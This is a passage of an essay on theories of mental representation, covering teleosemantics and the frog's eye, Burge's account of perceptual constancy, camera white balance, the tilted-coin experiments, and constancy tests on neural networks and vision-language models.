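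Real bacteria are more complicated than Dretske's example. *Anomalous Magnetic Orientations of Magnetosome Chains in a Magnetotactic Bacterium* explains that the magnets reduce a three-dimensional search to a search along a line, usually for the boundary between water with oxygen and water without it. *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), a Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution news report, says that northern bacteria in the laboratory swim toward magnetic north in response to high oxygen. The field therefore supplies the line, and the oxygen level affects which way they swim along it. Dead cells also line up with a field, like compass needles, so the magnets seem to work more as a way of keeping the cell on a line than as an oxygen gauge.

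The same report describes a dumbbell-shaped bacterium from New England, nicknamed the barbell, that instead swims south in high oxygen. If its alignment means "less oxygen to the north", the barbell always swims the wrong way. It seems more likely that biologists didn't yet know what its magnets were for. If we have misunderstood a creature's biology, we can't reliably use a theory that derives content from function to work out what the creature represents.

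### What the frog's eye responds to

Frogs are a better test because researchers have recorded the signals between a frog's eye and its brain. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues placed an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across in front of a leopard frog's eye. They attached small objects to magnets on the inside and moved them with a larger magnet on the outside, while an electrode recorded from fibres in the optic nerve or from their endings in the brain. Earlier researchers had mostly used spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues also tried things a frog would want to eat or escape from.

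They found four main groups of fibres. One responds to sharp edges, whether moving or still, another to moving edges only, and another to dimming. The fourth, the "convexity detectors", responds to small dark objects with curved or pointed outlines. In one test, a detector with a field of view about seven degrees wide did not respond when a dark square eight degrees wide entered edge first, but responded well when it entered corner first. Convexity detectors also kept firing when a small object stopped inside the field, until a tenth of a second of darkness ended the response.

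The team's best-known test used a colour photograph of flowers and grass from a frog's point of view. A convexity detector didn't respond when they waved the photograph about seven inches from the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call convexity detectors "bug perceivers", and asked, "Could one better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug?"

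The name implies more than the recordings showed, since the frogs lay still under a damp cloth and caught nothing. Free-moving frogs will starve among motionless food and jump at almost any small moving object, but the recordings didn't show which signals in the brain cause this behavior.

Jörg-Peter Ewert began to answer this in the late 1960s with experiments on common toads. He put a toad in a glass container, moved pieces of black card around it, and counted how often it turned to follow them. A narrow strip moving lengthwise, like a worm, made the toad turn often. The same strip got almost no response when it stood upright and moved sideways. Ewert and his colleagues found that the responses of cells in the toad's retina didn't reliably distinguish the two cases, but those of some cells in the optic tectum, the main visual area of its brain, did. When they damaged a region in front of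 the tectum, the toads snapped at almost anything that moved, including the experimenter's hand.

The fibres that Lettvin and colleagues studied are probably involved only in an early stage of prey detection, and the state that guides the frog's snap occurs in the brain. In most of their examples, philosophers treat the two as one and ask what "the frog's detector" represents.

### Food, or something small and dark

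When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, the detector's signal could mean "fly", "food" or "something small, dark and moving". Only the last is true of the pellet. Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which meaning is right, because if all the small dark things in the pond were flies, a frog that snapped at small dark things did as well as one that snapped at flies.

The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, and that two features can occur together when only one of them makes a difference. The heart makes a thumping sound as it pumps blood, for example, but only the pumping helped animals survive. In the frog's case, however, both features made a difference. The ancestral frog was fed both because it responded to small dark things and because those things were nutritious. Karen Neander illustrated this with an antelope gene that changes haemoglobin so that it takes up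 more oxygen, which lets the antelope climb higher and reach better grass. All of these effects helped to preserve the gene, so its history doesn't single out one of them as its function.

Ruth Millikan chooses by looking at the user of the signal. In her theory, a *producer* makes a representation and a *consumer* acts on it. In the frog, the producer is the eye and the consumer is the mechanism that aims the tongue. The content is the condition that had to hold for past consumers to succeed in the way that led natural selection to preserve them. Snapping helped frogs when there was food where the tongue landed, so the signal means that there is food at that place and time, and the pellet causes an error. The consumer in the bacterium needs water with less oxygen, not north as such, so Millikan would choose the last row of the table.

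The theory also handles more complex signals well. A honey bee that has found nectar performs a waggle dance for other bees, and the length and direction of its run correspond to the distance and direction of the nectar. When the dance changes, so does the place where the nectar must be for the bees that follow the dance to find it. The chapter *Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to monkeys that climb trees when they hear one call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive, which is when there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake, respectively.

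Millikan's critics object that her theory may make the content too detailed. An infected fly doesn't help a frog, and neither does a healthy one if a crow is waiting nearby, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow about". Paul Pietroski imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads because the hill is safe. On Millikan's theory, the state means "fewer snorf this way". But a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to look at a red flag.

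Millikan accepts this result. She points out that an animal can look for food even though nothing in its eye responds to nutritional value, so a state need not represent what triggers it. This reply is fair for food but less convincing for the kimu, because the red flag attracts them whether or not snorf are there.

Neander starts with the system that produces the signal and argues that sensory systems have *response functions*, which are functions to enter a certain state in response to a certain cause. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier sums up Neander's 2017 account as the claim that a non-conceptual state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. No frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured it for that sensitivity. The signal therefore means something like "small, dark and moving", and the kimu's state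 means "red". Collier contrasts this with a theory on which the state's function is only to *covary* with F. That theory can assign a different content, because two things can vary together without either causing the other.

On Neander's account, a frog that swallows a pellet has seen it correctly, but the pellet happens not to be food. A brain-damaged toad that snaps at a hand is in error, because something large shouldn't cause the state it is in. Neander thinks contents of this kind suit the science of vision, which explains how animals register visible features before they register anything hidden. *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, a discussion of Neander's book on the subject, points out that her account covers only low-level states of this sort. It isn't meant to explain thoughts about tomorrow, which can't be caused by tomorrow itself.

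Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), starts instead from tasks. A system has a *task function* when it produces some outcome reliably in varied conditions and natural selection, learning, design or the system's own survival has helped stabilise that outcome. A state represents a condition when the connection between them helps explain how the system succeeds at its task. A frog's task includes getting food, and it succeeds only if there is something edible where it snaps. Shea's view of the frog is therefore close to Millikan's, but he also requires the state to have a connection with the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation, and he doesn't require the function to come from evolution.

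It is hard to choose between "food" and "small, dark and moving" in general, because each explains something that the other doesn't. The visible features help predict which pieces of card a toad will follow, while food explains why snapping was ever useful and what has gone wrong when a frog's stomach is full of lead. Ewert's results suggest that both could have a place, with cells early in the visual system representing visible features and the later state that directs the snap representing prey. There would still be more than one candidate for what the later state represents, since a worm-shaped strip of card also triggers it.

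David Papineau, another early defender of teleosemantics, accepts that the content may be indeterminate in an animal without separate beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett goes further and denies, even for human beings, that a hidden fact decides between two equally well supported accounts of a function. Millikan (2000) replies in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that such uncertainties are "local, not holistic", and that most natural functions are definite within fairly narrow limits. That seems right about hearts and many states of an eye, but the frog may be one of the local exceptions.

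### Why the content should be out in the world

The contents considered so far all concern things outside the animal. But the frog's signal, like the figure in the parking unit, also has nearer causes, such as the dark patch moving across the retina. The *distality problem* is to explain why the signal represents the thing outside and not the patch. If it represented the patch, we couldn't explain why the frog aims its tongue at something several centimetres away. People, too, walk up to a chair and sit on it because they see a solid thing across the room rather than a pattern of light.

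A theory based only on information tends to favour the nearer cause. Suppose the fly affects the light and the light affects the cell, and the fly has no other influence on the cell. Then

I(fly; firing) ≤ I(light; firing),

where I is *mutual information*, the average amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Each step can lose information about the fly, but no step can add any. However good the frog's eyes are, the firing depends at least as closely on the light as on the fly. The same difficulty comes up in neuroscience. Baker and colleagues describe cells in the first visual area of the cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image or the boundary between two objects.

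Adding function doesn't immediately settle whether the signal from a frog's eye represents flies or the light from them. If natural selection favoured the eye for responding to flies, it also favoured the eye for responding to that light. Millikan can reply that light doesn't feed a frog, but her critics ask why the light isn't also among the conditions that the signal needs, since no frog could catch a fly without it.

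Dretske's solution relied on learning. An animal that knows a fox only by its shape might be detecting just the shape. But if it can keep learning new signs of a fox, such as its smell or bark, there is no fixed list of stimuli for its state to represent. The state represents the fox, which the signs have in common. Barry Loewer objected that the list becomes fixed when the animal dies. The proposal also implies that no innate state can misrepresent. Yet a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest before it has learned anything, could presumably mistake a pebble for an egg.

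Neander's answer works for innate states and is probably the best of these. She agrees that natural selection favoured the frog's eye for responding to the light as well as to the small dark thing. But she argues that the eye responded to the thing by responding to the light, and not the other way round, so the content is the small dark thing.

The weakness is in deciding where the series of means ends. Flies may gather over rotting weed, and the eye then responds to weed by responding to flies. The obvious reason to deny that the signal means "rotting weed" is that frogs don't eat weed. But this reason appeals to what benefits the frog, which is Millikan's test, and Neander set that test aside when she excluded food. She could answer that the eye responds to weed only in some ponds, but the same is true of flies if some ponds have only beetles. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*,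 argues that even Neander's theory doesn't secure distal content, and adds a requirement of perceptual constancy, the capacity to register the same property even when the stimulus from it changes.

### A relay or a representation

William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), doubts that detectors of this kind represent anything. Pulling a gun's trigger reliably moves the firing pin forward, which sets off the cartridge, and the gunsmith put the pin there for that reason. By Dretske's standard, the pin has the function of indicating that someone has pulled the trigger. But we can explain how a gun works without saying that the pin *represents* the trigger's position. The pin is a relay, which passes an effect from one part to the next. Ramsey thinks a cell in the frog's eye is also a relay if it only passes on the effect of a moving speck to the muscles of the tongue.

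The frog's ability to make mistakes doesn't distinguish it from the gun. If a twig catches the trigger, the gun fires when it shouldn't, although every part works as the gunsmith intended. We could say that the pin misrepresented somebody as wanting to shoot, but that would add nothing to the explanation that a twig caught the trigger. The distance between the frog and the fly doesn't help either, since the wire of an old servants' bell could run the length of a house and would still be a relay.

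A better reply is that some detectors do more than trigger a fixed response. A toad turns toward prey at the edge of its view, walks closer if the prey is in front but out of reach, and snaps if it is close enough. The toad's visual system has to register where the prey is, because different movements depend on that. Describing this as information about prey is useful because it groups responses that have little in common as muscle movements. The bacterium's magnets don't support such a description, because the field turns the whole cell, as wind turns a weathervane, and no further state stands for the direction.

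This reply concedes much to Ramsey, since it makes representation a matter of degree and accepts that the simplest detectors do not represent. The encyclopedia entry allows that the bacterium may not either. The parking unit falls in between. If its stored distance only switches on a buzzer at one metre, the unit can be described as a relay. If the car uses the same figure to set the rate of the beeps, draw a diagram on the dashboard and steer into the space, it is much harder to explain what the figure does without saying that it stands for the distance to the wall.

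### Where a machine gets its functions

Parking units don't evolve by natural selection, so their functions need another source. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) considers a coin tester in an American soft-drink machine. When somebody inserts a quarter, the tester goes into a state Dennett calls Q and accepts the coin. Sometimes a worthless metal disc also puts it into Q. Dennett argues that only the intentions of its designers, owners and users make the tester a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-discs.

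Dennett then moves the tester to Panama, whose quarter-balboa coins from 1966 to 1984 matched American quarters in size, weight and material. The tester accepts them without any internal change. If the local soft-drink company chose the tester to accept quarter-balboas, he says, accepting its first one is a success, and American quarters now count as fakes. If the tester arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing until somebody sees a use for it. So on his view present use can replace the original design, provided that somebody selects the machine for that use.

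Dretske regarded functions of this kind as merely *assigned*. The tester's states mean something to us, and he was looking for states that mean something to the system itself. He told Dennett that a machine could acquire such states by learning from its surroundings, but couldn't have them when first built. Dennett replied that if an engineer's purposes make a machine's meanings second-hand, natural selection makes ours second-hand too. He imagined a robot built to protect a sleeping owner until the year 2401, able to make its own plans and alliances, and compared it with animals, which evolution shaped to preserve their genes.

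Fodor's objection to the learning answer was that nobody can say when an animal stops learning and its mistakes start to count. Does a whistle blow? With many neural networks, something close to a whistle does. Developers train the network, then fix its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and put it to use. In the simplest method of training, each weight w changes after a batch of examples by the rule

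new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where L measures the network's error on those examples and η sets the size of the step. The rule strengthens a connection when a stronger one would have reduced the error. So we can often explain why a connection is there by what it did for the network during training, which is the kind of explanation that philosophers give for hearts. Training doesn't make copies of successful networks as evolution does with animals, but Justin Garson has argued that selection can also work by keeping some things and discarding others.

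Training can reward something that the designer didn't intend. In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to label an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture, so it mislabelled a husky photographed in the snow.

The classifier raises the same problem as the frog, with wolves in place of food and snow in place of small dark things. A state inside the classifier responded to snow, and doing so reduced training error, so by Neander's test the state represents snow and is correct about the husky's surroundings. Millikan would ask what had to be true for the output to succeed. In training, it succeeded when the picture showed a wolf, so the label "wolf" is false of the husky. The designer's intention also supports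 calling the label false, but it doesn't settle what the inner state represents, because designers seldom intend anything about a particular state inside a neural network. Williams and colleagues list inputs, outputs, training examples and relations to other states among the things that might determine what a network's vector represents, but in this classifier they don't all support the same content.

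A ski resort could install the same classifier to check its slopes for snow, and treat "wolf" as a signal to open the lifts. Labelling a husky in the snow "wolf" would then no longer be an error. As with the coin tester, nothing inside the machine has changed, so on a theory that allows for this, the weights alone can't determine the content.

Present use also has limits as a source of function. If a part's function is just what it now contributes to the whole, a broken part has no function that it is failing to perform. A parking unit that always stores 2.0 metres would count as working, because its function would be to produce that number. To call it broken, we have to refer to what the maker built it to do, what similar units do, or what the driver relies on it for.

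Theories that rely on history have the opposite problem. Donald Davidson imagined a Swampman, an exact physical double of himself that forms by chance in a swamp. It has no history of selection, so most teleosemantic theories imply that its states represent nothing, although it would talk and act just as Davidson did. Dretske defends this implication with a chance double of his old car, whose "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the level in the tank. He says we have no grounds for calling the gauge broken, because it wasn't made to measure fuel. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a post on a discussion forum, would ascribe meaning to Swampman's thoughts, because they are still well explained as optimised to match the world.

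A random number generator could in principle produce the same weights as a trained image classifier. On a strictly historical theory, the accidental network would represent nothing, while the identical trained one would represent wolves, snow or both. Shea's account is slightly less strict, because the accidental network could gain functions once it began to learn or somebody put it to use. It would still be odd for an engineer looking for the cause of a wrong answer to begin by asking which network had been trained, because she could find the state that responds to snow in either one, and changing it would have the same effect on the answer.

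## A camera that corrects for the colour of the light

White paper reflects about 90 per cent of the light that falls on it, and medium-grey paper about 18 per cent. Suppose a white sheet lies in a dim corner that gets 100 units of light, and a grey sheet lies by a window that gets 500. Each sheet sends a camera the light it receives multiplied by the share it reflects:

- white sheet: 100 × 0.90 = 90 units
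- grey sheet: 500 × 0.18 = 90 units

The two readings are the same, and both measure the light correctly, but the surfaces differ. Someone standing in the room would normally see that one sheet is white and the other grey. Psychologists call this capacity *lightness constancy*. Similarly, colour constancy lets us see a shirt as blue in both sunshine and lamplight.

The American philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that perception begins with capacities like these. On his view, having the function of responding to something isn't enough to represent it, so neither the reading of 90 nor the alignment of a magnetic bacterium represents anything.

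### Burge's line between sensing and perceiving

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge distinguishes perception from *sensory registration*. A state registers a stimulus if it depends on the stimulus and has the function of doing so. The camera's reading registers the light in this sense. Burge thinks that calling the reading "accurate" when 90 units arrive would explain nothing, because the light and the sensor already explain the reading.

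According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge takes the defining task of perception to be overcoming *underdetermination*, the fact that the light reaching the eye is compatible with many different scenes. The visual system settles on one scene through automatic processes that favour the causes most common in the animal's surroundings. Burge calls the regularities in these processes "formation principles". The visual system follows them without representing them, as the solar system does Kepler's laws. In unusual surroundings the same processes produce an illusion. To explain the illusion, we have to mention both how the surface was and how the animal saw it, so accuracy has a place in the explanation that it lacked before.

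Burge says that constancies are certainly sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. They also give him an answer to the distality problem, because a state that stays the same while the light changes is a poor candidate for representing the light.

Frogs seem to pass his test. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, cite later research in which frogs usually ignored small dark spots on the retina that came from large, distant objects, but responded to large spots that came from small objects nearby. The frogs were responding to something closer to an object's real size than to its size on the retina.

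Burge also denies that accuracy is a kind of biological success. In an interview (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*), he says that the job of perceptual states is "to get something right, not to get something done". An animal might benefit from a predator detector that goes off too often, because the running keeps it strong. Each false alarm would then be good for the animal but still be false. Millikan could reply that natural selection kept the detector because it sometimes detected real predators, but she would have to show that this mattered more than the exercise.

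### The grey-world rule

A digital camera measures red, green and blue light separately, and the colour of the lighting affects all three readings. White paper under a yellowish lamp reflects more red light than blue. Automatic white balance is meant to remove this tint. One of the simplest methods, the *grey-world rule*, relies on the colours in a typical scene averaging out to grey, so if the average colour of a picture is yellowish, the light was probably yellowish. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) traces the rule to a 1980 paper by Gershon Buchsbaum.

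Suppose the average readings across a picture are 120 for red, 100 for green and 80 for blue. To bring all three averages to 100, the camera multiplies every pixel by a *gain* for each channel:

gain = 100 / average, which gives 0.83 for red, 1 for green and 1.25 for blue.

A sheet of white paper in this picture might have readings of 240, 200 and 160. The correction changes these to 200 in every channel, which is neutral. Under a bluish light the same paper might have readings of 160, 200 and 240, but the averages would shift too, so the output would again be 200 in every channel.

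When a hedge fills the picture in neutral light, the red, green and blue averages might be 60, 100 and 40. The rule doesn't distinguish green leaves from green light, so the camera multiplies red by 1.67 and blue by 2.5, and the hedge comes out grey.

| | White paper, yellowish light | White paper, bluish light | Leaves only, neutral light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from the surface (red, green, blue) | 240, 200, 160 | 160, 200, 240 | 60, 100, 40 |
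| Averages for the picture | 120, 100, 80 | 80, 100, 120 | 60, 100, 40 |
| Gains | 0.83, 1, 1.25 | 1.25, 1, 0.83 | 1.67, 1, 2.5 |
| Output for the surface | 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 200 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Is the output right about the surface's colour? | yes | yes | no |

The readings from the hedge and the arithmetic were all correct. But a grey wall under a green lamp could have produced exactly the same readings, and the output would have been right for the wall. Manufacturers therefore seldom use the rule alone. One remedy is to limit the gains to those that suit daylight and ordinary lamps, which are rarely as green as a leaf.

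White balance doesn't help with the two sheets of paper, because it multiplies both readings of 90 by the same gains. Telling them apart takes a rule about brightness. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge’s Defense of Perceptual Content*, describe one from the psychologist Alan Gilchrist's theory of lightness, on which the visual system takes the brightest surface to be white. If a second white sheet lies by the window, it sends 500 × 0.90 = 450 units. The grey sheet beside it sends a fifth as much, so its reflectance comes out as a fifth of 90 per cent, or 18 per cent, which is correct. The white sheet in the corner needs a separate comparison, because comparing it with the white sheet by the window would also give 18 per cent. This rule can also fail, as white balance does with the hedge. In 1929 the psychologist Adhémar Gelb reported that a black disc looks white when a hidden spotlight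 makes it the brightest thing in view.

### Whether the camera perceives

The camera has much of what Burge asks for. It gives the same output for the same paper under different lights, it relies on a regularity that it doesn't represent, and it goes wrong where that regularity fails. To explain what is wrong with the picture of the hedge, we have to compare the output with the leaves, because the camera measured the light correctly.

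One could reply that each output value can be read as describing how a pixel's reading compares with the average for the picture, rather than as describing a surface. The values for the hedge are then all true. But this description leaves out why engineers would want to divide by the average, which is that the average usually reveals the colour of the light.

Another difficulty is that most camera makers want photographs that people like, and people like a sunset to look warm. A camera that removed the orange tint completely would show the white boats in the harbour more accurately but would be worse at its job. Burge's distinction between getting something right and getting something done therefore counts against the ordinary camera. It counts less against a camera that sorts tomatoes by ripeness, even if both run the same white-balance program, because the sorting camera has to identify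 the tomato's colour under whatever lamp the factory uses.

Constancy is only part of Burge's account of perception. On his account, a perceptual state picks out a particular thing and attributes a property to it, whereas the grey-world rule changes every pixel in the same way without picking out a sheet of paper. Finding and following individual objects is, however, a large part of what a driverless car does. Burge also holds that perceptions belong to a whole animal, which uses them to eat, mate and navigate.

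These requirements exclude the camera, but they leave it unclear how much constancy itself contributes to representation. Burge defines a constancy as a capacity to *represent* something as the same while the stimulus varies. If we have to know that a state represents something before we can call the capacity a constancy, we can't use constancies to determine where representation begins. Adams and Maher describe a constancy mechanism without using the word "represent", as one that gives a single type of response to varying stimuli and so tracks a single type of distal thing. The camera has such a mechanism, though an unreliable one. So either this kind of mechanism isn't sufficient for representation, or a fairly simple camera represents the colours of surfaces.

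### Objections to the line

Some critics doubt that the stimulus is as ambiguous as Burge supposes. If one surface reflects twice as much light as its neighbour, the ratio between the two readings is the same under a dim lamp and a bright one, although both readings change. In 1994 David Foster and Sérgio Nascimento showed that the ratios between the responses of the eye's colour-sensitive cells to different surfaces also change very little under different kinds of daylight. Perhaps the visual system only registers these ratios. It would then achieve constancy merely by registering a more complicated feature of the light.

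Ratios can't be the whole explanation, because they give only relative lightness. Surfaces that reflect 90 and 45 per cent of the light have the same ratio as surfaces that reflect 20 and 10 per cent, but the first pair looks white and grey and the second looks much darker. The edge of a shadow can also produce the same ratio as a change of paint. To see specific shades, the visual system also needs something like Gilchrist's rule, which can give the wrong answer even when the eye registers every ratio correctly.

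Ganson and colleagues accept that vision often has to go beyond its data, but they argue that constancy and underdetermination don't always occur together. When you look at a nearby object, your eyes turn inward, and the visual system can work out the distance from the angle between them. For eyes 6.4 centimetres apart and an angle of 3.7 degrees, the distance is

d = 3.2 cm / tan(1.85°) ≈ 99 cm.

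Calculating distance from the angle between the eyes' lines of sight is geometry, with no assumption about which scenes are likely, yet Burge treats it as a clear case of perception. He answers this objection by saying that the angle doesn't guarantee an object at that distance. Ganson and colleagues reply that the calculation is only meant to find the distance to the point where the eyes are aimed, and the angle is enough for that.

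Their example of constancy without underdetermination is the fruit fly. Fruit flies turn to follow any movement of their surroundings. But turning makes the surroundings sweep across the fly's eyes in the opposite direction, so a fly that couldn't allow for its own movement would keep turning back. The fly can allow for its movement by using the commands it sends to its muscles. This gives it a kind of constancy without having to guess anything. Burge describes similar cases as computation without representation.

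The parking unit with a temperature sensor is in nearly the same position. The temperature supplies information that the echo time lacks, as the muscle commands do for the fly, so the unit gets the distance right in warm and cold air. But the unit still relies on an assumption about what is likely, namely that a pulse arriving after its burst is an echo of that burst. A neighbouring car's pulse can cause a false reading by breaking that assumption, much as the hedge breaks the grey-world rule. Burge could therefore count the unit's figure as a perception of an obstacle or as mere computation, depending on which problem he thinks the unit is solving.

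These examples count against using constancy to identify everything that psychologists call perception. They count less against the claim about lightness, where constancy and guesswork occur together.

Ganson and colleagues also argue that even a state produced by a constancy may have content that explains nothing. An opera singer who loudly sings "coffee please" can shatter a glass with the sound, but the waiter brings coffee because of what the words mean. Suppose an insect flies to blue surfaces by a fixed reflex and can pick them out in sun or shade. If the world changed so that its inner state no longer correlated with blue, the insect would still fly toward whatever produced the state. By contrast, a rat that has learned to follow white walls to food gives up when the walls stop leading to it. They conclude that meaning affects the rat's behaviour but not the insect's.

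A defender of Burge can reply that the content explains the insect's success, not its wing movements. The insect reaches blue flowers in many different lights, and the only thing its successful flights have in common at the start is the colour of the surface. Ganson and colleagues allow that constancy helps to explain such successes, but they call the content "deflationary", as they would a thermostat's. The comparison seems unfair, because the temperature of a thermostat's metal strip explains everything the thermostat does, whereas no single property of the light reaching the insect explains why it treats a sunlit flower and a shaded one alike.

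Adams and Maher ask why it should matter that constancies concern distant things. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body is too cold, and a feverish person can shiver when it isn't. Burge doesn't count shivering as a representation, partly because it responds to the state of the body itself. But the temperature of the body is as real as the shape of a table. Nor does it seem to matter whether the stimulus varies. The outline of a sphere stays round from every side while the outline of a cube changes, and nobody would say that we represent cubes but not spheres. (Burge can reply that constancy belongs to the capacity for seeing shapes, which handles both.)

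Adams and Maher mainly propose that a system is subject to a standard of accuracy in its own right only if it can change its behaviour in response to inaccuracy. Constancy mechanisms are often somewhat wrong, and they can't correct themselves. Their size estimates, for example, fall between an object's real size and the size of its image on the retina. Adams and Maher think these mechanisms represent only as parts of something larger. They suggest vervet monkeys as a possible case of such correction, since adults may punish young monkeys that give the wrong alarm call.

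The camera illustrates Adams and Maher's point. It could check its output by averaging the corrected picture again, but this would find no error in the grey hedge, because all three averages would now be 100. A photographer who compares the picture with the leaves and switches the camera to its daylight setting does correct the error. Still, the proposal may require too much of the visual system. In Aristotle's example, the sun looks a foot across even to people who know better, and this appearance seems to be inaccurate although vision never corrects it. Adams and Maher could answer that the person can correct the mistake even though the visual system can't. But that makes the person's abilities part of what gives the visual state its content, which Burge wanted to avoid.

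In *The Innocent Eye* (2014), Nico Orlandi accepts that seeing a white sheet represents something, but denies that earlier visual states, such as responses to edges in the image, represent anything. On this view, evolution and learning have fitted the visual system to its surroundings so well that one state leads to the next without the early ones standing for anything. Orlandi agrees with Burge about the retina, but allows fewer representations between the retina and the percept.

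The camera's gain of 1.25 for blue is a state of this intermediate kind. It could represent the light as short of blue, or it could be only a step in the arithmetic. Evidence about people gives some support to Orlandi. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues note that people can have good colour constancy while judging the colour of the light rather poorly, so constancy doesn't require an estimate of the light that the perceiver can report, though it may require an unreportable one. In a camera, we can look for other uses of the gain. Many cameras save their gains with the unprocessed picture, and editing software uses them to display the colour of the lighting and let the photographer adjust it. It is easier to say what the gain represents when it does more than pass a signal along in this way.

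### The tilted coin

If constancy separates a thing from the stimulus it produces, we might expect to stop perceiving the stimulus once they are separated. A circular coin turned 60 degrees away from you casts an outline half as wide as it is tall, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. You see that the coin is round, but philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about whether it also looks elliptical.

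Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone tested this in 2020 without asking anyone how the coin looked. Morales illustrates the method in *Philosophy of Perception in the Laboratory* with a red book, which is harder to find among orange books than among green ones because the orange ones look more like it. Participants saw an elliptical coin beside a circular one and had to pick out the elliptical coin as fast as they could. They took longer when the circular coin was tilted to project a similar ellipse than when it faced them. The team found this slowdown in all nine experiments, including some with real wooden coins, and concluded that the elliptical shape persists in perception after people have recognised the circle.

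The philosopher and Johannes Burge, a vision scientist, replied in *Shape, perspective, and what is and is not perceived* (Burge and Burge, 2022). They argue that the experiments show nothing about the perception of ellipses. The outlines alone distinguish the two coins when the circular one faces the viewer, but when it is tilted, people have to rely on shading, the visible rim and other cues, which Burge and Burge consider weaker. Weaker cues make people slower and less accurate, and accuracy did fall from 98.5 to 94.6 per cent in the first experiment. Removing those cues wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody could then tell a tilted circle from an ellipse.

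Morales and Firestone, in *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*, answer that a visible rim should make the tilted circle easier to reject, and that we should expect lower accuracy if the coins look alike. They take the point about weak cues more seriously. In one experiment, participants had to look at the coins for a full second before answering, and in others real coins stayed in front of them for nearly half an hour. The slowdown remained, although the extra time should have removed most of it if the only problem had been working out which coin was round.

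That makes it likely that the projected shape still affects what people do, but not that they perceive an ellipse. In a commentary published with Morales's account, Jonathan Cohen notes that a reaction time includes every step from the eye to the key press, so it can't show whether the interference happens in vision or later. A reader, Assaf Weksler, suggests that early visual areas, which respond to the orientation of edges in the image, could cause the delay without changing how the coin looks.

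The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Burge and Burge grant that we are often aware of an elliptical shape when we look at a tilted plate. They say we *sense* this shape and perceive only the round plate and its slant, though the sensed shape affects how we perceive the plate. Morales and Firestone reply that they only meant to show that a tilted circle and an ellipse look alike in some respect. *Perspectival shapes are viewpoint-dependent relational properties* (2022) takes the further position stated in its title. On this view, a tilted coin's being elliptical *from here* would be a fact about the coin and a place, as its being to your left is. If so, we could perceive it without perceiving anything on the retina.

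The experiments have a modest consequence for Burge's line between sensing and perceiving, namely that a state on the sensing side can still influence behaviour after the constancy has operated. Such a state is a candidate for representing the projected shape by Baker and colleagues' standard of use, but not on Burge's account, because use alone doesn't give it accuracy conditions.

### Constancy in neural networks

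Heidari-Gorji and colleagues compared people and a neural network in a virtual office and a virtual landscape. The network takes an ordinary image and estimates the colour of the surface at every pixel. Ten people in each setting memorised a grey lizard under neutral light. The light then changed to one of five colours, and after a minute they had to pick the same lizard out of five.

One of the five, R, had the same surface as the original. Another, T, sent the eye the same light as the original had, so anyone who matched the stimulus and ignored the lighting would choose it. From each person's choices, the team estimated the colour that would look like a perfect match, and calculated an index:

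constancy = |T − match| / |T − R| × 100%.

A match at T scores 0, a match at R scores 100, and a match three quarters of the way from T to R scores 75. The index measures how far somebody has gone from matching the light to matching the surface, the step that interests Burge.

The team then removed cues. In one version, each lizard sat on a leaf that kept the same apparent colour whatever the light. In others, the team added coloured objects or recoloured the scenery to offset the tint of the light, so that the average colour no longer revealed it. The grey-world rule fails in these scenes, as it does with the hedge. Constancy was high for both people and the network in the ordinary scenes, and fell in similar ways when the team disrupted the colours around the lizard or the scene's average colour. Human vision therefore seems to depend partly on something like the grey-world rule.

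The network has a better claim than the camera to represent surface colour, because the researchers trained it to reduce its error in estimating that colour rather than to produce pictures that please photographers. But nothing in the network uses its estimates. The researchers cut the lizards out of its output, averaged their colours and calculated which one it would have "chosen". They had also tuned part of the network on the ordinary versions of the same scenes, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on other scenes.

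Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, at least produce their own choices. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes tests of colour, size and shape constancy, and raises the worry that a model might rely on colour patterns from its training data. For example, the model could call a banana yellow under any light because bananas are usually yellow.

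*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) largely avoids this problem by testing glossiness and metallic appearance on computer-generated spheres and blobs. In the simplest task, where guessing would score 50 per cent, 12 models and a group of people chose which of two objects had the same material as a reference object. Either the lighting or the shape differed from the reference.

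| | Lighting changed | Shape changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.3% | 83.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, the best model at this task | 79.9% | 74.1% | 77.0% |

The best model scored slightly higher than people when the light changed and clearly lower when the shape changed. It also tended to do worse on the comparisons that people found difficult. The two versions of an older model, LLaVA-1.6, scored 49.9 per cent, about what guessing would give.

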